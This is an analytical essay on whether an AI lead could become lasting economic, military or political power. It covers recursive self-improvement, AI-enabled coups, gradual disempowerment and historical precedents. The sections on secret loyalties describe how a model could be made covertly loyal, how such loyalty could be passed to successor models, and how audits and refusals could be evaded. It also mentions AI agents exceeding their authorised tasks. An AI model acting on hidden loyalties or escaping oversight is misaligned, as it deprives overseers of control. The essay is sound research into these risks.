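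A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests it could buy sites for power plants before others saw their value, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, or file huge numbers of patents. Space matters most in the long run because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If countries claimed space in proportion to their economies, one with 60% of world output would get 60% of the new resources and keep that share even after others caught up in technology. It would gain a larger share only if early arrivals could keep later ones out, which Forethought doesn't try to settle.

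### The AI research feedback loop

Factories take time to build, so people who expect a sudden lead mostly expect it to begin in software. A better model could help researchers find better algorithms, which would produce a still better model from the same computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop would have to be for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

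Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The loop sustains itself if:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much more capable models add to research effort, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much better algorithms add to capability. If the product of these three quantities is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the improvements get smaller, and sustaining fast progress requires more and more people and chips.

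Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate with public data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They set $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ to 6.5, and set $r$ to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. With these values, the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

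The best available figure for that increase is weak. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

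Even so, the loop could help a leader. On these figures the product of the three terms is about 0.6. In the same model, adding staff and chips produces long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency, and a loop of that strength multiplies this growth by $1/(1-0.6)$, or about 2.5. A developer with such a loop could progress much faster than a rival without one, but its progress would slow if its budget stopped growing.

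Better data could easily change this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year across all stages of training. If research effort had still tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. If efficiency had tripled while research effort grew tenfold, the threshold would rise to about 32%. Research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

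Computing power could also limit the loop, even if AI became an excellent researcher. Developers need it to test ideas, and some new algorithms may help only when a developer trains larger models. Part of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI speeds up the parts it is good at and progress then stalls on the rest.

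They also think AI progress is more likely to speed up soon on narrow tasks than on broad ones. AI can practise making programs run faster by itself, because a computer can check the results. A computer can't easily check whether a business strategy or a military plan is good. A developer could therefore gain an enormous lead in optimising algorithms but a much smaller one in most of the economy.

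A strong loop gives one developer a widening lead only if that developer can keep its improvements to itself for long enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that do AI research and share some of their improvements, and finds that the group as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no member would be on its own. Nobody would pull ahead if everyone received each improvement immediately, but rivals who received them a year late would fall behind as the follower in the table does. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small gap in technical skill could then become a large gap in power between companies or states.

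### Fixed costs and large pools of capital

A large seller of AI also has a more ordinary advantage. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $F$ and serving each customer costs $c$, the average cost per customer with $n$ customers is:

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50. A company with 100 million customers has an average cost of $60 per customer, while one with 10 million has an average cost of $150. The larger company could make a good profit at a price of $100, which would ruin the smaller one. The same model can also plan holidays and find errors in code, so a company can spread the cost of training over many markets. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded from these economies of scale and scope that only a few companies would probably supply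 the most advanced models.

The market became more competitive soon afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead in September 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Users comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models would prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time. With products this similar, companies cut prices until they barely covered the cost of serving customers.

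The scale argument could still turn out to be right. Companies that charge only what it costs to serve customers never recover the cost of training, so some will probably run out of money or merge. But high fixed costs do more to limit how many companies survive than to determine which ones do. They didn't protect OpenAI's technical lead from competitors willing to spend similar amounts. For a lead to last, training would have to become too expensive for newcomers, or the leader would need something newcomers couldn't buy.

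Over decades, who owns capital could matter more than which company had the best model. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that human labour has kept inequality from growing without limit. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and wages rise. If machines could do all the work, extra robots would be useful even without more workers to use them, and nearly all income would eventually go to the robots' owners.

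Capital is distributed much less evenly than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If almost all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. It would probably become more unequal, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation.

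The gap would widen if some owners saved more or earned higher returns. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half the income. After 30 years, the saver is about four times as rich. Trammell and Patel also expect large investors to earn higher returns, because they can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries could also lose their best way to catch up, since they have mostly grown by giving under-used workers better equipment.

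All this depends on the full automation of work and on governments not taxing capital heavily enough to offset the trend. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says he found the argument hard to keep track of because it involves several separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out. If a robot became obsolete after two years, its owner would have to spend much of the income from it on a replacement, and the owner's fortune would grow more slowly. The argument also favours whoever owns the most capital when automation arrives, so an early lead in AI would help only if its holder had already turned it into ownership of capital.

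Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of information. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and its producers struggle to earn a living. AI makes it easier to extract value from what others have published. Vincent and colleagues think the gains will go to organisations with enough capital to use information on a large scale or keep it secret. In the extreme, they imagine a "capital singularity" in which a few organisations, or even one, control nearly everything. But cheap copying can also make a lead harder to keep because, as they note, AI companies try to train their models on the outputs of rivals' better ones.

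Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need physical capital. If it acquired $1 trillion worth and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought had estimated that, soon after AI matched human workers, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would turn $1 trillion into only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. It later decided that it should have considered the much better AI that a burst of automated research might produce, which made the scenario more plausible. It still thought the company was unlikely to succeed, partly because the government would have strong reasons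 to step in.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A country with 99% of world output could presumably dominate all its rivals, and so would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Some people expect a country to gain that advantage much sooner by military means.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine and describe its steps without endorsing it. A country or company automates AI research, and its lead grows until rivals can't catch up. It uses the resulting AI to develop new weapons and produce them in large numbers. It can then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, or threaten to, and force them to shut down their own AI programmes. The doctrine also assumes that people can control the AI, since winning the race would otherwise give them no power.

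Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Other supporters of the doctrine expect cyberattacks to disable a rival's ability to retaliate. These predictions concern weapons that don't exist yet, so nobody can test them the way AISI tests hacking.

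Nuclear deterrence sets a very high standard for such weapons. Suppose a country has 200 warheads left after an attack and the attacker's defences stop each one with a probability of 99%. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of stopping all 200 is:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

At least one warhead would get through about 87% of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defences would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. An attacker would also need to be confident of these figures without a realistic test. A cyberattack on the rival's command system could prevent any launch, but the attacker would then be relying on a single operation working the first time. AISI's cyber ranges simulate companies' networks, so success on them is little evidence that a model could carry out such an attack.

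Better AI could design an interceptor quickly, but a country would still have to build thousands of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a new power plant or high-tech factory takes around one to three years to build, leaving aside permit delays, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. In the paper's example, automated factories double in number about every two and a half years. At that rate, expanding industry tenfold would take about eight years, and a one-year lead in AI would probably have disappeared by then. But the paper also estimates that robots could earn enough to double their own number in six months, in which case a tenfold expansion would take less than two years. The case for a quick military victory through mass production therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody has measured because such factories don't yet exist.

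Rivals could use that time to steal the model itself, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*, or the designs of the weapons. Automated research would leave fewer people to bribe, as the LessWrong commenter pointed out. But until robots could build, transport and maintain the weapons, people would have to, and spies could recruit them. A rival could also keep its own deterrent working without matching the leader's whole arsenal, for instance by learning how to get past the new defences.

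Rivals could also attack first. If one country were about to make itself safe from nuclear retaliation, others would have reason to act while their weapons still worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as a serious cause of war and adds that a leading power may also attack a rival about to overtake it. Large data centres and weapons factories would be hard to hide. A country that relied mainly on software could conceal its progress better, but rivals who knew they might get no warning could become more willing to attack on weak evidence.

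Aschenbrenner proposes that once the US is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal in which it promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of AI. He hopes this would avoid last-ditch military attempts to sabotage Western AI. The deal would work only if the other side believed that it had lost and that the US would keep its promise after it no longer had to. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that a state that won the race would necessarily remain stable, since people inside it could still fight over control of the AI.

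## Why AI could free rulers from needing other people

Who controls a state usually depends on whom people will obey. A president who has lost an election and wants to stay needs soldiers to guard the palace, officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to fund the government. If enough of them refuse, the president has to leave. Some people worry that AI could remove this constraint, even in a country with no lead over its rivals.

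### The argument from cooperation

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, set out this argument in September 2026 in the first post on the team's blog. He wrote that the views were his own and not the company's. He starts from the claim that holding political power means controlling the legitimate use of violence, which has always required the cooperation of soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy. Taxes on other people's wages and production paid for all of this, and those people had to be willing to pay. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that rulers had only opinion to support them.

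AI could do each of these jobs. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could run most of the bureaucracy, and the state could get its revenue from data centres instead of workers. The state would then no longer have to bargain with society as a whole. Ball thinks this could happen while people still vote and have rights on paper. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written protections with no power behind them.

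In Dahl's terms, citizens have power over a ruler to the extent that their refusal to cooperate changes what the ruler does. If a strike or mutiny no longer stops anything, that power falls towards zero, even if citizens still have the right to strike.

Refusal could lose its force well before machines did everything. Suppose an order succeeds if a share $\theta$ of the necessary work gets done, and machines that always obey do a share $a$. The share of the remaining people who must cooperate is:

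$$c = \frac{\theta - a}{1 - a}$$

Suppose a ruler needs 60% of the work to get done. Without machines, the ruler needs 60% of the workers. If machines do 30% of the work, the ruler needs 43% of the remaining workers. If machines do 50%, the ruler needs 20% of them, and if machines do 60%, the ruler needs nobody. This assumes that any worker can replace any other. If every order depended on a few technicians whom nobody could replace, they could block any order even if machines did 95% of the work.

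Ball thinks power can also be spread too thinly, as in a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions. He prefers the approach of the American founders, who set ambitious people and institutions against each other so that none could dominate. He also wants to be able to trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation. These are aims more than a plan, and he says his team has many more questions than answers.

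### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the same dependence on people, but their argument doesn't require a ruler who wants to escape it. In their view, governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people in this way. In the US, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. If AI did the work, people would lose most of that income and the influence that came with it.

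Kulveit and colleagues consider how AI could affect a state's taxes, security forces and laws. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or help them prosper. Today's governments have to avoid angering their police and armies too much, because those forces could overthrow them or stand aside while others did, but automated forces would do neither. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, they could become too complicated for people to challenge without an AI's help.

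This could happen without anyone intending it. A ministry might replace its staff because AI is cheaper, and an army might do the same because it fears a rival will do it first. The results could look good for years, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay well off but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. They doubt that one part of society would rescue another. For example, companies that got rich by replacing workers could use their profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more.

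Ball worries about a few actors who dominate everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which power passes to AI systems that no person really directs. Ordinary people would be equally powerless in both scenarios, but only Ball's would concentrate power in a few people. So evidence that citizens are losing influence, such as a falling share of income from work, doesn't by itself show that someone else is gaining it. The two could also happen in sequence, since a would-be dictator could take power more easily in a country that had already replaced most of its officials with AI for ordinary reasons.

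*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People who were losing their jobs could still vote, and for some time they could still strike, and they might well use both to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that held back would lose ground to others. That seems right for weapons, but a country could probably keep human judges and tax inspectors without losing a war as a result.

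### What oil states suggest

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil revenue. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax get less involved in politics, and a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If they are right, AI profits could have the same effects.

The statistical evidence on whether oil makes governments more authoritarian is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. But comparisons between countries can mislead about cause, because bad government may keep a country from developing other industries and so leave it dependent on oil.

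In their 2011 paper *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to get around this by following each country over a long period. If oil causes dictatorship, a country should become less democratic as it relies more on oil. They found no such pattern, and many of their results pointed slightly the other way.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of developing countries' oil income, which governments then took over. On this view, a study that begins much earlier also includes decades when oil couldn't have had this effect.

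If Andersen and Ross are right, the money can free a government from needing its citizens only if it reaches the government. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and some may struggle to tax a foreign one. They would be more like an oil-producing country in 1950, with the profits going to a company abroad. The evidence is also better on whether oil keeps existing dictators in office than on whether it brings down established democracies, and Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil.

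Evidence from oil states can test only the part of the argument about taxes. A state funded by oil still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, so even a very strong link between oil and dictatorship would be weak evidence about a state that needed none of them.

### Three ways AI could help a small group take over

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen if someone tried to seize power. They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI is well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

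Davidson and colleagues' first concern is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Leaders have to earn people's loyalty, and even a dictator can lose it, but an AI could be trained to obey one person whatever happened. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because many people will want government and military AI to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to ask for obedience. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. That would be hard to decide, since in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal.

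An AI could also have a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to create such an AI. Today the executive would need help from engineers, who might object or tell others. If AI did the research, there might be few people left to notice. A secretly loyal system could then build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army might buy one of them years later.

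Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs, the AI research feedback loop or a government merger of AI projects could leave one project far ahead. Access could then narrow within that project. Many employees can use the best models today because they need them for their research. If AI took over the research, they would no longer need access, and a chief executive or head of state could cite security to restrict it while keeping their own. This risk exists even if nobody has put AI into the army or the civil service.

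Openly loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access to advanced AI each make the others more likely. An AI that openly obeys a chief executive could help hide loyalties in later models. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal model could do its best work only for the person it served, which would in practice give that person exclusive access even if everybody used the same model. Multiplying three small probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the danger.

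### Coups by robot and coups by decree

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to seize power with military AI, and propose rules that would make each of them harder.

| Route | Must the army already use autonomous weapons? | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons put one leader's orders first | Yes | Divide control among several officials |
| The weapons are secretly loyal to someone else | Yes | Develop them with AI from several independent projects |
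| The plotter hacks the weapons | Yes | Use the best cyber AI to secure them before others can use it |
| The plotter builds new weapons in secret | No | Require substantial government oversight of weapons development |

The plotter might not need much of the army. Davidson and colleagues report that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explained why in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, most soldiers side with them and the coup succeeds. Davidson told Filan that 10%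 of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

However, soldiers stand aside partly because they are afraid and don't know what their colleagues think, whereas machines would do so only if somebody had designed them to. An army could instead order its robots to defend the elected government, but they would need some way to identify which side that was. The examples also come from countries with weak institutions, and mature democracies have rarely had even an attempted military coup.

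Democracies have been vulnerable to elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power one at a time. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian this way, and Davidson and colleagues also count Hungary and Poland as cases of backsliding. AI could help such a leader even without robots. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every opponent for every minor offence. Loyal AI could replace officials, including those who run elections, who would have refused to cooperate or told the press. A leader whose AI was much better than the opposition's could also get better advice on campaigns, alliances and legal loopholes.

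This route will probably be available first, because automating office work requires no new weapons or factories. It is also harder to recognise, because each step may be legal and an honest government could automate the same offices to save money.

AI could matter even more after a coup than during it. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that needed other people to make the country work, and became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back. A ruler who could replace those people with AI would have less reason to give up power, and could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

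### Searching for a hidden loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a definition by Kwon and colleagues, under which a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Such a loyalty is dangerous only if nobody finds it in time. A narrow loyalty makes the model do one fixed thing in one fixed situation, while a broad one leaves the model to decide when and how to help. A coup would probably need something close to a broad loyalty, because nobody could specify every useful action years in advance.

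Researchers have tested whether auditors can find objectives deliberately hidden in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test, used 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, which the models had been trained not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator identified a model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest.

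In one respect, these figures overstate the investigator's ability, because it was told that each model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. A real auditor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find and would have to worry about false accusations. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues used a cheap investigator model, and a better one might have found more.

Access to the training data seems to help auditors detect secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits from the outside rarely detected a narrow secret loyalty, while checks of the training data did better. Models can also be trained to report on themselves. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained this way admitted to a hidden objective almost every time, even when instructed to conceal it, while models without this training never did.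 The detection score was 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms.

These methods would work much better against an outsider or a rogue employee than against the company's chief executive. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could skip the honesty training or give auditors an edited copy of the data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could also tamper with the AI that checks the data. An auditor would need original records kept by people the executive couldn't overrule.

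It is also unclear how far the results apply to broad loyalties. Most earlier work is on backdoors, where an attacker chooses in advance both the trigger and the resulting bad behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this research is not enough for secret loyalties. A broad loyalty might have no fixed trigger to search for, but it would affect the model's behaviour in more situations, giving more chances to catch it. Nobody yet knows whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty.

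Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, are fairly hopeful about detecting secret loyalties because each one has to benefit somebody. Auditors can ask who that might be and test whether the model treats that person differently. They mention a publicly available frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The example doesn't prove intent, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes spot favouritism. They would have much less chance of spotting it in a model that only the developer could use.

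### Could other people still stop it?

Davidson and colleagues think a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar AI, because other groups could keep it in check. But they worry that access will become much less equal. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking within months, which gives some reason to doubt that it will. Even so, a short lead could be enough for a coup, which takes days. Institutions also need more than a good model to keep a ruler in check. A court with a brilliant legal AI could quickly establish that a president had broken the law, but it would still depend on somebody with weapons to enforce the ruling.

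The AI itself might refuse to help, since developers already train models to turn down harmful requests. It can't be bribed or made to fear for its family, so it could in principle be more reliable than a soldier. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in such refusals, but they see several ways around them. Companies keep versions with few safeguards for research, and staff can retrain a model. A plotter could also lie to it about what was happening. An AI that followed the law literally might accept a loophole that a human officer would reject. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend logging how staff use AI and requiring several people to approve access to the versions without safeguards.

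Refusal raises another problem, because somebody has to decide which orders the AI will refuse. If a company decided this for an army's robots, it would gain a great deal of power over the government. Publishing the rules and letting the legislature approve them would help, though generals may still not want weapons that can refuse their orders.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Ball points to the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, when AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators hadn't anticipated or authorised. Someone who handed an army to such a system might lose control of it. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it would do little to protect people from a reckless one.

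Armies may also be slow to adopt fully autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition, especially between the US and China, will push them to move faster, and that a coup needs only part of the army. The argument from competition is more convincing for forces that face a foreign enemy than for those at home, because a country could send robots to the front and keep human soldiers in the capital without weakening its defence much. Keeping human soldiers there wouldn't stop an elected leader from dismantling checks through the civil service, or prevent a secret build-up of weapons.

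Such a build-up would need factories, materials and electricity. Today, nobody could raise a private army without large numbers of people noticing. Davidson and colleagues think AI could change this by doing the physical work too, and cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to under $1 once production expands. Replacing workers with robots would remove many potential whistleblowers, but it wouldn't hide a factory from satellites or from the company that supplies its power. More plausibly, a company could openly build a huge robotics industry for ordinary customers and convert it to weapons only when the government tries to break it up.

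Machines also need fuel, spare parts and new chips, and people could refuse to supply them. Refusing would do little to stop a week-long coup, because the weapons could run on existing stocks. It would matter more over the following years, when a new dictator would need workers at home and advanced chips from foreign suppliers. The dictator could force the workers to continue, as past dictators often have, but foreign governments could cut off the chips if they were willing to lose the trade.

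## What past technological leads did for those who held them

Historians can now read some of the files kept by states and companies that held technological leads. A lead is secret until outsiders learn that it exists, and exclusive until a rival has something equivalent. One period can last decades longer than the other, and we can't tell from either how much the holder gained.

### Bletchley Park

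During the Second World War, Britain and its allies read many of the messages that Germany enciphered with its Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England then continued this work on a huge scale. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

Ultra, Britain's intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, was of little use at first. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992), the official historian of wartime intelligence, dates its first real contribution to the spring of 1941, a year after Bletchley began reading Enigma regularly. Until then the British lacked the expertise and secure procedures to put the messages to practical use. Even good intelligence could not make up for weak forces. The defenders of Crete had full details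 of the German plan of attack in May 1941 and still lost the island, although they inflicted very heavy losses.

Ultra made the most difference at sea. After Bletchley broke the naval Enigma in June 1941, the British could steer convoys away from German submarines. Shipping losses to submarines fell from 282,000 tons a month to 120,000 in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that the change saved about 350 ships. But in the autumn of 1942 the submarines returned to the North Atlantic with a new key that Bletchley couldn't read until December, and losses rose sharply. By March 1943 there were so many submarines that convoys couldn't avoid them even with good intelligence. The Allies defeated them that spring with stronger escorts, better radar and more aircraft, and Ultra made all of these more effective.

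Hinsley thinks the Allies would have won the war without Ultra, since Britain and the Soviet Union had both survived the worst attacks with little or no help from it. He also thinks the invasion of France might have had to wait until 1946 without it. He calls such reasoning difficult and even dubious, because nobody knows what else the Allies would have done, including with the atomic bomb. A later official history of GCHQ, the agency that succeeded Bletchley, concludes that people have overstated how much Bletchley shortened the war, according to The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort 'overstated'*. The disagreement is about Dahl's $p_2$, here what would have happened without Ultra, and it may never be settled even if more archives become available.

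The British government kept Ultra secret for much longer than it expected to. Its intelligence chiefs warned in July 1945 that nobody should ever disclose it, according to government files examined in *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004). GCHQ wanted to use similar methods against future enemies, and it feared that Germans would claim they had not lost fairly. Officials doubted they could keep the secret, because any historian who compared British and German records would notice that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to have relied on spies. So the government recruited official historians, told them about Ultra and had them write histories that did not reveal it. It also screened the memoirs of generals and ministers.

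Tens of thousands of people had worked on Ultra or on wartime deception. Aldrich credits former insiders, more than journalists or historians, with ending the secrecy. *The Rush to Transparency* (Schaefer, 2024) reports that in 1974 the government allowed a former officer, Group Captain Winterbotham, to publish *The Ultra Secret* and decided to release most of the decrypted messages. The historian David Kahn, reviewing the book that December, called Ultra the greatest secret of the war after the atomic bomb.

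An AI company would struggle to match Bletchley Park's secrecy. Bletchley's staff had signed the Official Secrets Act, and most believed they were helping to defeat Hitler. AI researchers often move to competitors, and breaking a non-disclosure agreement rarely leads to prison. AI-assisted hacking does resemble Ultra, because using either one can alert the target and end the advantage. The Germans could have changed their ciphers if they had understood why their ships kept sinking, so before attacking a convoy, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the Germans to see.

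### A discovery that GCHQ couldn't use

GCHQ later discovered public-key cryptography but gained almost nothing from it. Previously, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had needed to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key private to decrypt it. Much of the internet's security now depends on this method.

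James Ellis of GCHQ proposed public-key encryption in an internal report in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, unaware of this work, published the idea in 1976. A year later, three researchers in Massachusetts announced RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ disclosed its papers only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented public-key encryption in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

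GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, but it had the idea to itself for only six of them and Cocks's method for four. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that people were now considering possible applications for the technique, but by then anyone could read about it. GCHQ probably had little need for it, because a government can send keys by courier and the computers of the time were slow. The greatest demand came later, from strangers who wanted to do business over the internet. The American inventors of RSA patented it and founded a company to sell it.

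Leading AI developers also work on similar problems at the same time, so a developer that hides a discovery could lose its lead just as quickly. The comparison is weaker on usefulness, because a better training method is valuable to a developer immediately, whereas GCHQ had solved a problem that its customers mostly didn't have yet.

### The nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The public learned of the bomb from the attack on Hiroshima, but the Soviet government had known much earlier from several spies on the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test a few days later, and President Truman announced the test in September. The Central Intelligence Agency had overestimated the American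 lead by nearly four years, judging mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb, though historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed and how much the Soviet Union's declaration of war did. The American nuclear monopoly was less useful in peacetime. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. The Western allies flew coal, flour and other supplies into the city for almost 11 months, until the Soviet Union gave up the blockade. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting at the transport planes.

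In mid-1948 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had only about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and some 30 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe, and a threat to destroy Moscow over access to Berlin would have been hard to believe. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the government refused. Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage leaves open whether the holder would use it, and Truman may not have had one.

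American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to how restrained the holder of an advanced AI would be. Nuclear weapons are useful mainly for threatening or causing a catastrophe, whereas a government could use AI to read another country's trade correspondence without killing anyone or admitting what it had done. A stolen AI model would also be easier to put to use than stolen bomb designs. After the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs to the Soviet Union, it still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model would have the finished product and would need only suitable computers to run it.

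### An aircraft that radar could hardly see

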